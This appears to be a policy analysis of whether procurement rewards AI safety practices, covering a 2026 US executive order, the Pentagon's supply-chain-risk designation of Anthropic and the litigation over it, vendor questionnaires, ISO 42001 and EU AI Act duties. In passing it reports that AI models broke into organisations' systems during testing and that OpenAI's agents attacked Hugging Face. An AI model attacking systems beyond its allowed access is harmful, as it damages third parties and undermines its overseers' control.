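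Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers of the most advanced models before they release them widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The concern is cybersecurity, since these models can find software flaws that attackers could use. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlights two elements: classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) would administer and a period for the government to review models before release.

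The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly says it is not intended to create a system of licences or permits. The NSA's director decides which models the reviews may include, and the order gives no specifics on safety testing, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department was already running voluntary tests.

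Taking part does not earn a developer a permit, because none is required. It also brings no known purchasing preference or legal protection. Participants may still learn from the NSA, which can test a model using classified knowledge of real attacks that no company has. They may also gain some goodwill, as with the White House Accord.

Avoiding government restrictions may be a better reason to take part. In the same month the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on the ground that users might get around their security restrictions. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the two sides agreed on safeguards within weeks and the government lifted the controls. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to settle such matters with the government before release.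 However, this protection is not a promised reward, and nobody has shown that a developer in the voluntary scheme would escape such controls.

### How the Pentagon shut out Anthropic

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had most of what a government might look for if it preferred to buy from trustworthy suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its Claude models had the highest security authorisations for cloud services that handle unclassified government information. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

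Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two, arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own.

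At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws intended to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

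The effects went well beyond the Pentagon. The NRC refused a request to authorise a Claude model on 28 February. An Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

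Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law sends challenges to a different one, and the courts reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, as the court saw it | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
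| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on the government's own conduct. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon installed it.

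The Washington court considered what a supplier does to its product, regardless of its reasons. The majority held that Anthropic was "manipulating" its product's design by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under this reasoning, a software company might also qualify as a risk if it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

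Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a serious argument, because an army needs to know that its tools will work in a crisis. But it justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, more easily than telling contractors to avoid Anthropic in unrelated business. The government conceded in the California case that no statute allowed that wider ban.

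The designation upheld in Washington is narrower. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. A contractor may not know whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude that indirectly supports a defence contract, and the National Law Review article suggests that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for businesses that rely on the company.

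The dispute is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

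Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. EU procurement law does limit the grounds for excluding a bidder, but member states can exempt contracts that touch their essential security interests. The difference between Europe and the US is therefore probably larger for a health ministry than for a defence ministry.

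### The value of a preference that a government can override

Anthropic's victory in California did not give it a right to sell to the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* stresses that nobody has to keep using the company's products. A court may stop a government from punishing a supplier, but it will rarely order the government to buy from that supplier.

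A company deciding whether to join a safety body should therefore discount promised contracts for the chance that they never arrive. In the invented example from the start, a firm saved 7 on regulation, gained 4 from contracts and paid 10 for membership, so it joined. If the contracts arrive only with probability q, the firm joins only when 7 + 4q is more than 10, which means q must be above 75%. A company that sees a one-in-three chance of losing the contracts in a political quarrel with its largest customer would stay out even if the safety body were unchanged, because q would be only about 67%.

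Political risk alone would not always make membership less attractive, because a government can exclude non-members too. Exclusion becomes a disadvantage of joining when the safety commitments themselves cause the dispute, as Anthropic's two restrictions did. If an industry body put such restrictions in its code, no member could accept an "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon's condition would then penalize membership, because rivals outside the body could take the contracts.

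The case is weaker evidence about preferences written into law, because the United States had not promised Anthropic any advantage for its safety policies. South Korea awards its bonus points in ordinary tenders, where a losing bidder can at least check whether officials applied them, and few suppliers will have a dispute with their government like Anthropic's. But trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

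The timing of the hearing also matters to a supplier. In the Alpine case, the Washington appeals court required a review before FINRA could expel a broker. In Anthropic's case, the same court accepted a hearing after the exclusion because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic was large enough to keep operating during the case, but a small AI company that had built its business around a government preference might not be able to.

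## What business customers ask of AI suppliers

Companies that buy AI mostly want evidence that a supplier will protect their data and provide a reliable service. Some accept a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, in place of a separate check. No published questionnaire or tender form seems to give credit for signing the EU code of practice or for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

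Private customers could start rewarding members of a safety body right away. But they have little reason to pay for protection against the worst harms from advanced AI, because those harms would fall mostly on other people.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to yearly review

Vendor due diligence is the checking a company does before it buys from a supplier. Suppose a bank wants software that summarises customers' complaints. The seller is a small company whose software runs on a model from a large AI developer.

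The bank first considers what could go wrong. Complaints contain account details, so a leak would be serious, and a bad summary could lead staff to dismiss a valid complaint. The bank then sends the seller a questionnaire asking where the data goes, whether anyone uses it to train models, whose model the software relies on and how the seller tested the summaries. ACC's *Vendor Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024) is a template for in-house lawyers, meant to help the customer decide what terms the contract needs.

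The bank also asks for evidence, because anyone can tick a box. For security, this is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, or a certificate for ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. For AI, it may be an ISO 42001 certificate.

The contract then makes the seller's answers binding. If the seller wrote that nobody trains models on its customers' data, the bank will want a clause saying so, so that it can end the contract or claim damages if the answer proves false. It may also want prompt warning of security incidents and notice before the seller switches to another model. Each year it asks for current certificates and checks what has changed.

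A certificate saves the seller work when a customer such as a bank asks for evidence, and again at each review, because one audit covers some of each customer's questions. In an invented example, answering one customer's questions about AI costs the seller $4,000 a year in staff time, and a certificate cuts this to $1,000. If the certificate costs $45,000 a year, the seller breaks even at 15 customers. A start-up with three customers would save only $9,000 a year in staff time, so it would do better to answer their questions without a certificate.

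The seller also gains a little if the model's developer has signed the EU code. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories commit to responding within 14 days when companies that build on their models request documentation. The seller can then answer the bank's questions about the model sooner. The developer's membership of the Forum would not shorten any of these steps unless the bank asked about it.

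### What buyers' own documents ask for

Under its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), Microsoft requires suppliers of AI systems to declare that they meet Section K, the AI part of its data protection requirements, and to back this with independent assurance. They can either pay an assessor to check them against Section K or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. The assessor's letter cannot list unresolved faults, so suppliers must fix any faults first.

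Microsoft makes independent assurance a condition of procurement and accepts the certificate as one way to meet it, much as INPO's accreditation is one way to satisfy the NRC's training rule. A nuclear plant without accreditation faces the regulator's own inspectors, whereas Microsoft relies on a private checker whether or not the supplier has a certificate. The certificate must also cover the service Microsoft is buying, so Microsoft tells sellers of online software not to send a security certificate for the data centre.

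Suppliers have 90 days each year to renew their declaration. A supplier that misses the deadline gets a "Red" status, and Microsoft cannot process new purchase orders covered by the programme until the supplier fixes this. New suppliers can't start work until they have met the requirements, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed the whole EU code, yet its guide mentions neither. The most likely reason is that most of its suppliers don't develop general-purpose models, so Microsoft would learn nothing by asking whether they had signed the code.

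Customers can also drop a safety requirement without consulting anyone. Schellman, a firm that assesses Microsoft's suppliers, reports in *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) that the March 2026 version of Microsoft's rules for suppliers no longer requires them to "red team" their AI systems, which means trying to make the systems misbehave before release. Microsoft also removed a duty to identify groups of people a system might harm and added a ban on prohibited AI practices. Schellman describes the revision mainly as consolidation, and suppliers may still red team their systems as part of the risk assessment Microsoft requires.

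American universities share a form called HECVAT, which gained AI questions in 2025. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025), a supplier fills it in once a year and can send it to any institution, and each institution can mark some answers as non-negotiable. The University of Massachusetts requires it from every supplier with an AI product. The form saves work for both suppliers and universities, but suppliers report their own answers.

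The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers both self-assessment and outside checks. At the first level of its public registry, a company describes its own controls by publishing its answers to the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), with no outside audit. The second level also requires an ISO certificate. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that ISO 42001 alone is not enough because the certificate shows that a management system exists, while the alliance's own list adds specific security controls.

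Some customers put their demands in a supplier code, a set of rules for everyone who sells to them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *AG Supplier Code of Conduct* has a section on responsible use of AI. Such sections still seem unusual. In a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations, only 15% had AI clauses in their supplier codes, according to a summary in stateofai.pages.dev's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*.

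### What an ISO 42001 certificate proves

An auditor who certifies a company against ISO 42001 examines how the company manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and whether it reviews its own work, but does not certify that any particular model is safe. A second standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets rules for certifiers' competence and consistency, which may reduce the difference between strict and lenient certifiers.

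An ISO 42001 certificate can show which sellers have thought about AI risk, but it is less useful for choosing between leading developers, because many of them have it. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, an article by the security company Bright Defense, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the holders. According to the blog post *The certificate you did not list*, Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. That was well over a year before it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. The certificate was never a guarantee against such incidents, but a customer who took it as evidence that the models were safe would have been mistaken.

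Customers now ask about AI, although the companies reporting this usually sell audits. In the *2026 Compliance Benchmark Report* by A-LIGN, an audit firm, four in five organisations said that customers had asked how they manage AI risk. A-LIGN surveyed 1,043 people in August and September 2025, and 85% of their companies had headquarters in the United States. A-LIGN's *Navigating Compliance in the UK & Ireland*, which drew on more than 200 compliance professionals, put the figure at 77%. Of these organisations, 56% planned to seek ISO 42001 certification, but planning takes little commitment, and the percentage that had obtained it would be more informative.

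A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* predicts that customers will routinely expect ISO 42001 certification within two years, though it concedes that the market has not fully caught up. The prediction is plausible because ISO 27001 has already become a routine request in business software, but A-LIGN would profit if companies believed it.

Senior managers seem less interested in suppliers' AI risks than purchasing staff are. A survey of 525 American professionals at companies with at least 500 employees found that only 36% of boards regularly discuss these risks (Schellman, 2026). Schellman, which commissioned the survey, sells ISO 42001 certification.

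### Why EU law makes buyers care about the model

Under the AI Act, the software seller in the example is a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into its own AI system. It has its own legal duties, which it can't meet without knowing something about the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must therefore give downstream providers enough information to understand what a model can and cannot do.

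The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model provider must give to companies building on its model, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the rules for acceptable use. The *Article 53* page notes that most open-source models are exempt from this duty, but those with systemic risk are not. A seller that builds on an exempt model may have less to show a customer such as a bank, but it can run its own tests on the model.

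EU law requires AI developers to give customers the information they need to use a model, but this does not include the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Developers of the most advanced models must document those results, which are evidence about catastrophic risk, for the AI Office.

Downstream providers can also complain to the regulator. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July 2026 for companies that think a developer has broken its duties. A complaint must give reasons, according to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A well-supported complaint can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry and demand information, according to Mondaq's article, but it does not settle whether the developer is at fault. Developers that sign the code can still face such complaints.

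The seller has a right to complain about the developer, but may hesitate to use it because its whole product depends on the developer's model. The bank only uses the software and does not have this right, though it can complain to a national authority.

The code covers only the developer's duties, so the developer's signature doesn't protect the seller. The seller must meet the duties that apply to its software, whoever made the model. If the software counted as high-risk, for example, the seller would need its own risk management once the high-risk rules apply, and couldn't use a copy of the developer's signed form instead.

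EU data protection law requires a company to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees for personal data. A bank can cite a supplier's approved certificate or adherence to an approved code as part of the evidence that it met this requirement. The AI Act has no similar provision for a bank that picks software built on a model whose developer has signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

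Customers still have a commercial reason to prefer developers on good terms with the AI Office, because a customer's software would stop working if the Commission took the model it relies on off the market. If the Commission treated signatories more gently, their models would be a safer choice. But so far it has asked the hardest questions of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, so a buyer would have trouble seeing any difference in treatment.

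### Schools and health-care buyers in Ohio

Supporters of private verification expect customers to reward it. Lauren Wilson, a senior director at Fathom, made this case in March 2026 to an Ohio House committee considering the state's IVO bill. According to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, she said that purchases between organisations were likely to come first, and that public school systems and health-care purchasers might prefer suppliers with an IVO's verification mark. She compared the mark to that of Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that tests product safety.

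The prediction is reasonable, since schools and hospitals hold sensitive records about children and patients, and many lack the staff to test an AI system. But Fathom promotes IVO laws and had hoped to become a certifier in California. The summary mentions no school or hospital that had promised to favour the mark. Universities, the nearest existing example, chose a questionnaire that suppliers fill in themselves, which suggests that education buyers may settle for something cheaper.

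### Whether customers can do what regulators do

Nuclear power customers do almost nothing to reward INPO membership. A household can't tell which plant produced its electricity. A large company that contracts for the output of one reactor could ask about the plant's INPO score, but INPO's reports are confidential.

AI customers choose their suppliers, and they can act faster than a regulator. Microsoft can block new orders to a supplier as soon as the supplier misses a deadline, without holding a hearing or proving that anyone broke the law. Customers can also refuse weak evidence. In A-LIGN's British and Irish survey, more than half of the respondents had had an audit report rejected, for reasons such as thin testing or distrust of the auditor. A-LIGN has an interest in warning companies off cheap auditors, but its finding still contrasts with Medicare's treatment of American hospitals,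 which get the same status whichever approved accreditor they pick.

A customer's power over a supplier depends on their relative size. Microsoft can impose 63 requirements on a small software company because the company needs the contract. That company can impose little on the developer whose model it uses, and a bank that buys the company's software is one step further away. Ordinary customers therefore have the least influence over the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

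Business customers also have the wrong motive, because the concerns they report, though sensible, are about their own business. In Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, companies buying AI agents prioritized security credentials and how well the agents connect with their other systems, and worries about data and cybersecurity held them back most.

A business customer may gain far less from a safer AI model than society does. Suppose a developer could add safeguards that cut the yearly chance of someone using its model to cause €10 billion of damage from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected saving for everyone together is €1 million a year. A bank that would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage can expect to save €100 a year, so paying €200 more for the safer model would be irrational in purely financial terms.

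The bank's interests partly overlap with public safety. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, any company that lets an agent work inside its systems has good reason to ask how the developer keeps agents under control, because it could be attacked too. The same company has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Even a conscientious customer usually asks only about the product it is buying. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, so a questionnaire about a finished product would probably miss them.

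### Whether common audits would change what customers reward

Customers arguably ignore catastrophic risk partly because they cannot compare developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine each leading developer as a whole, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally. Auditors would give full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and customers would see a summary.

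Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. With these levels in place, a bank could ask an AI supplier for a level 2 audit as easily as it asks for an ISO 27001 certificate.

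Third-party audits are not yet common enough for customers to use them to compare AI suppliers. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments and that its members often differ in their aims and approaches. A customer who compared two developers' reports might therefore be comparing two different tests.

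The results would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Yearly reviews like the bank's would be too infrequent to keep up. A customer would need to watch for expired findings and have a contract that specified how it should respond to them.

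Better information wouldn't give the bank a stronger reason to choose the safer model, which would still be worth only €100 a year more to it. However, asking for an audit costs the customer almost nothing, because the developer pays, so companies might add the request to their questionnaires out of habit, and developers might get audited to avoid losing sales. Customers who don't much care about the answer may then accept the cheapest audit that meets the requirement. Brundage and colleagues recognise the risk of a "checkbox exercise" and want a public-interest body to oversee the auditors. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so they have a stake in the market as well as experience of it.

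They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence, and require the leading developers to carry explicit insurance against AI-related risks. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would bear far more of the loss than the bank would, so it would have a much stronger reason to read the audit closely. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer has a similar reason to read INPO's evaluations.
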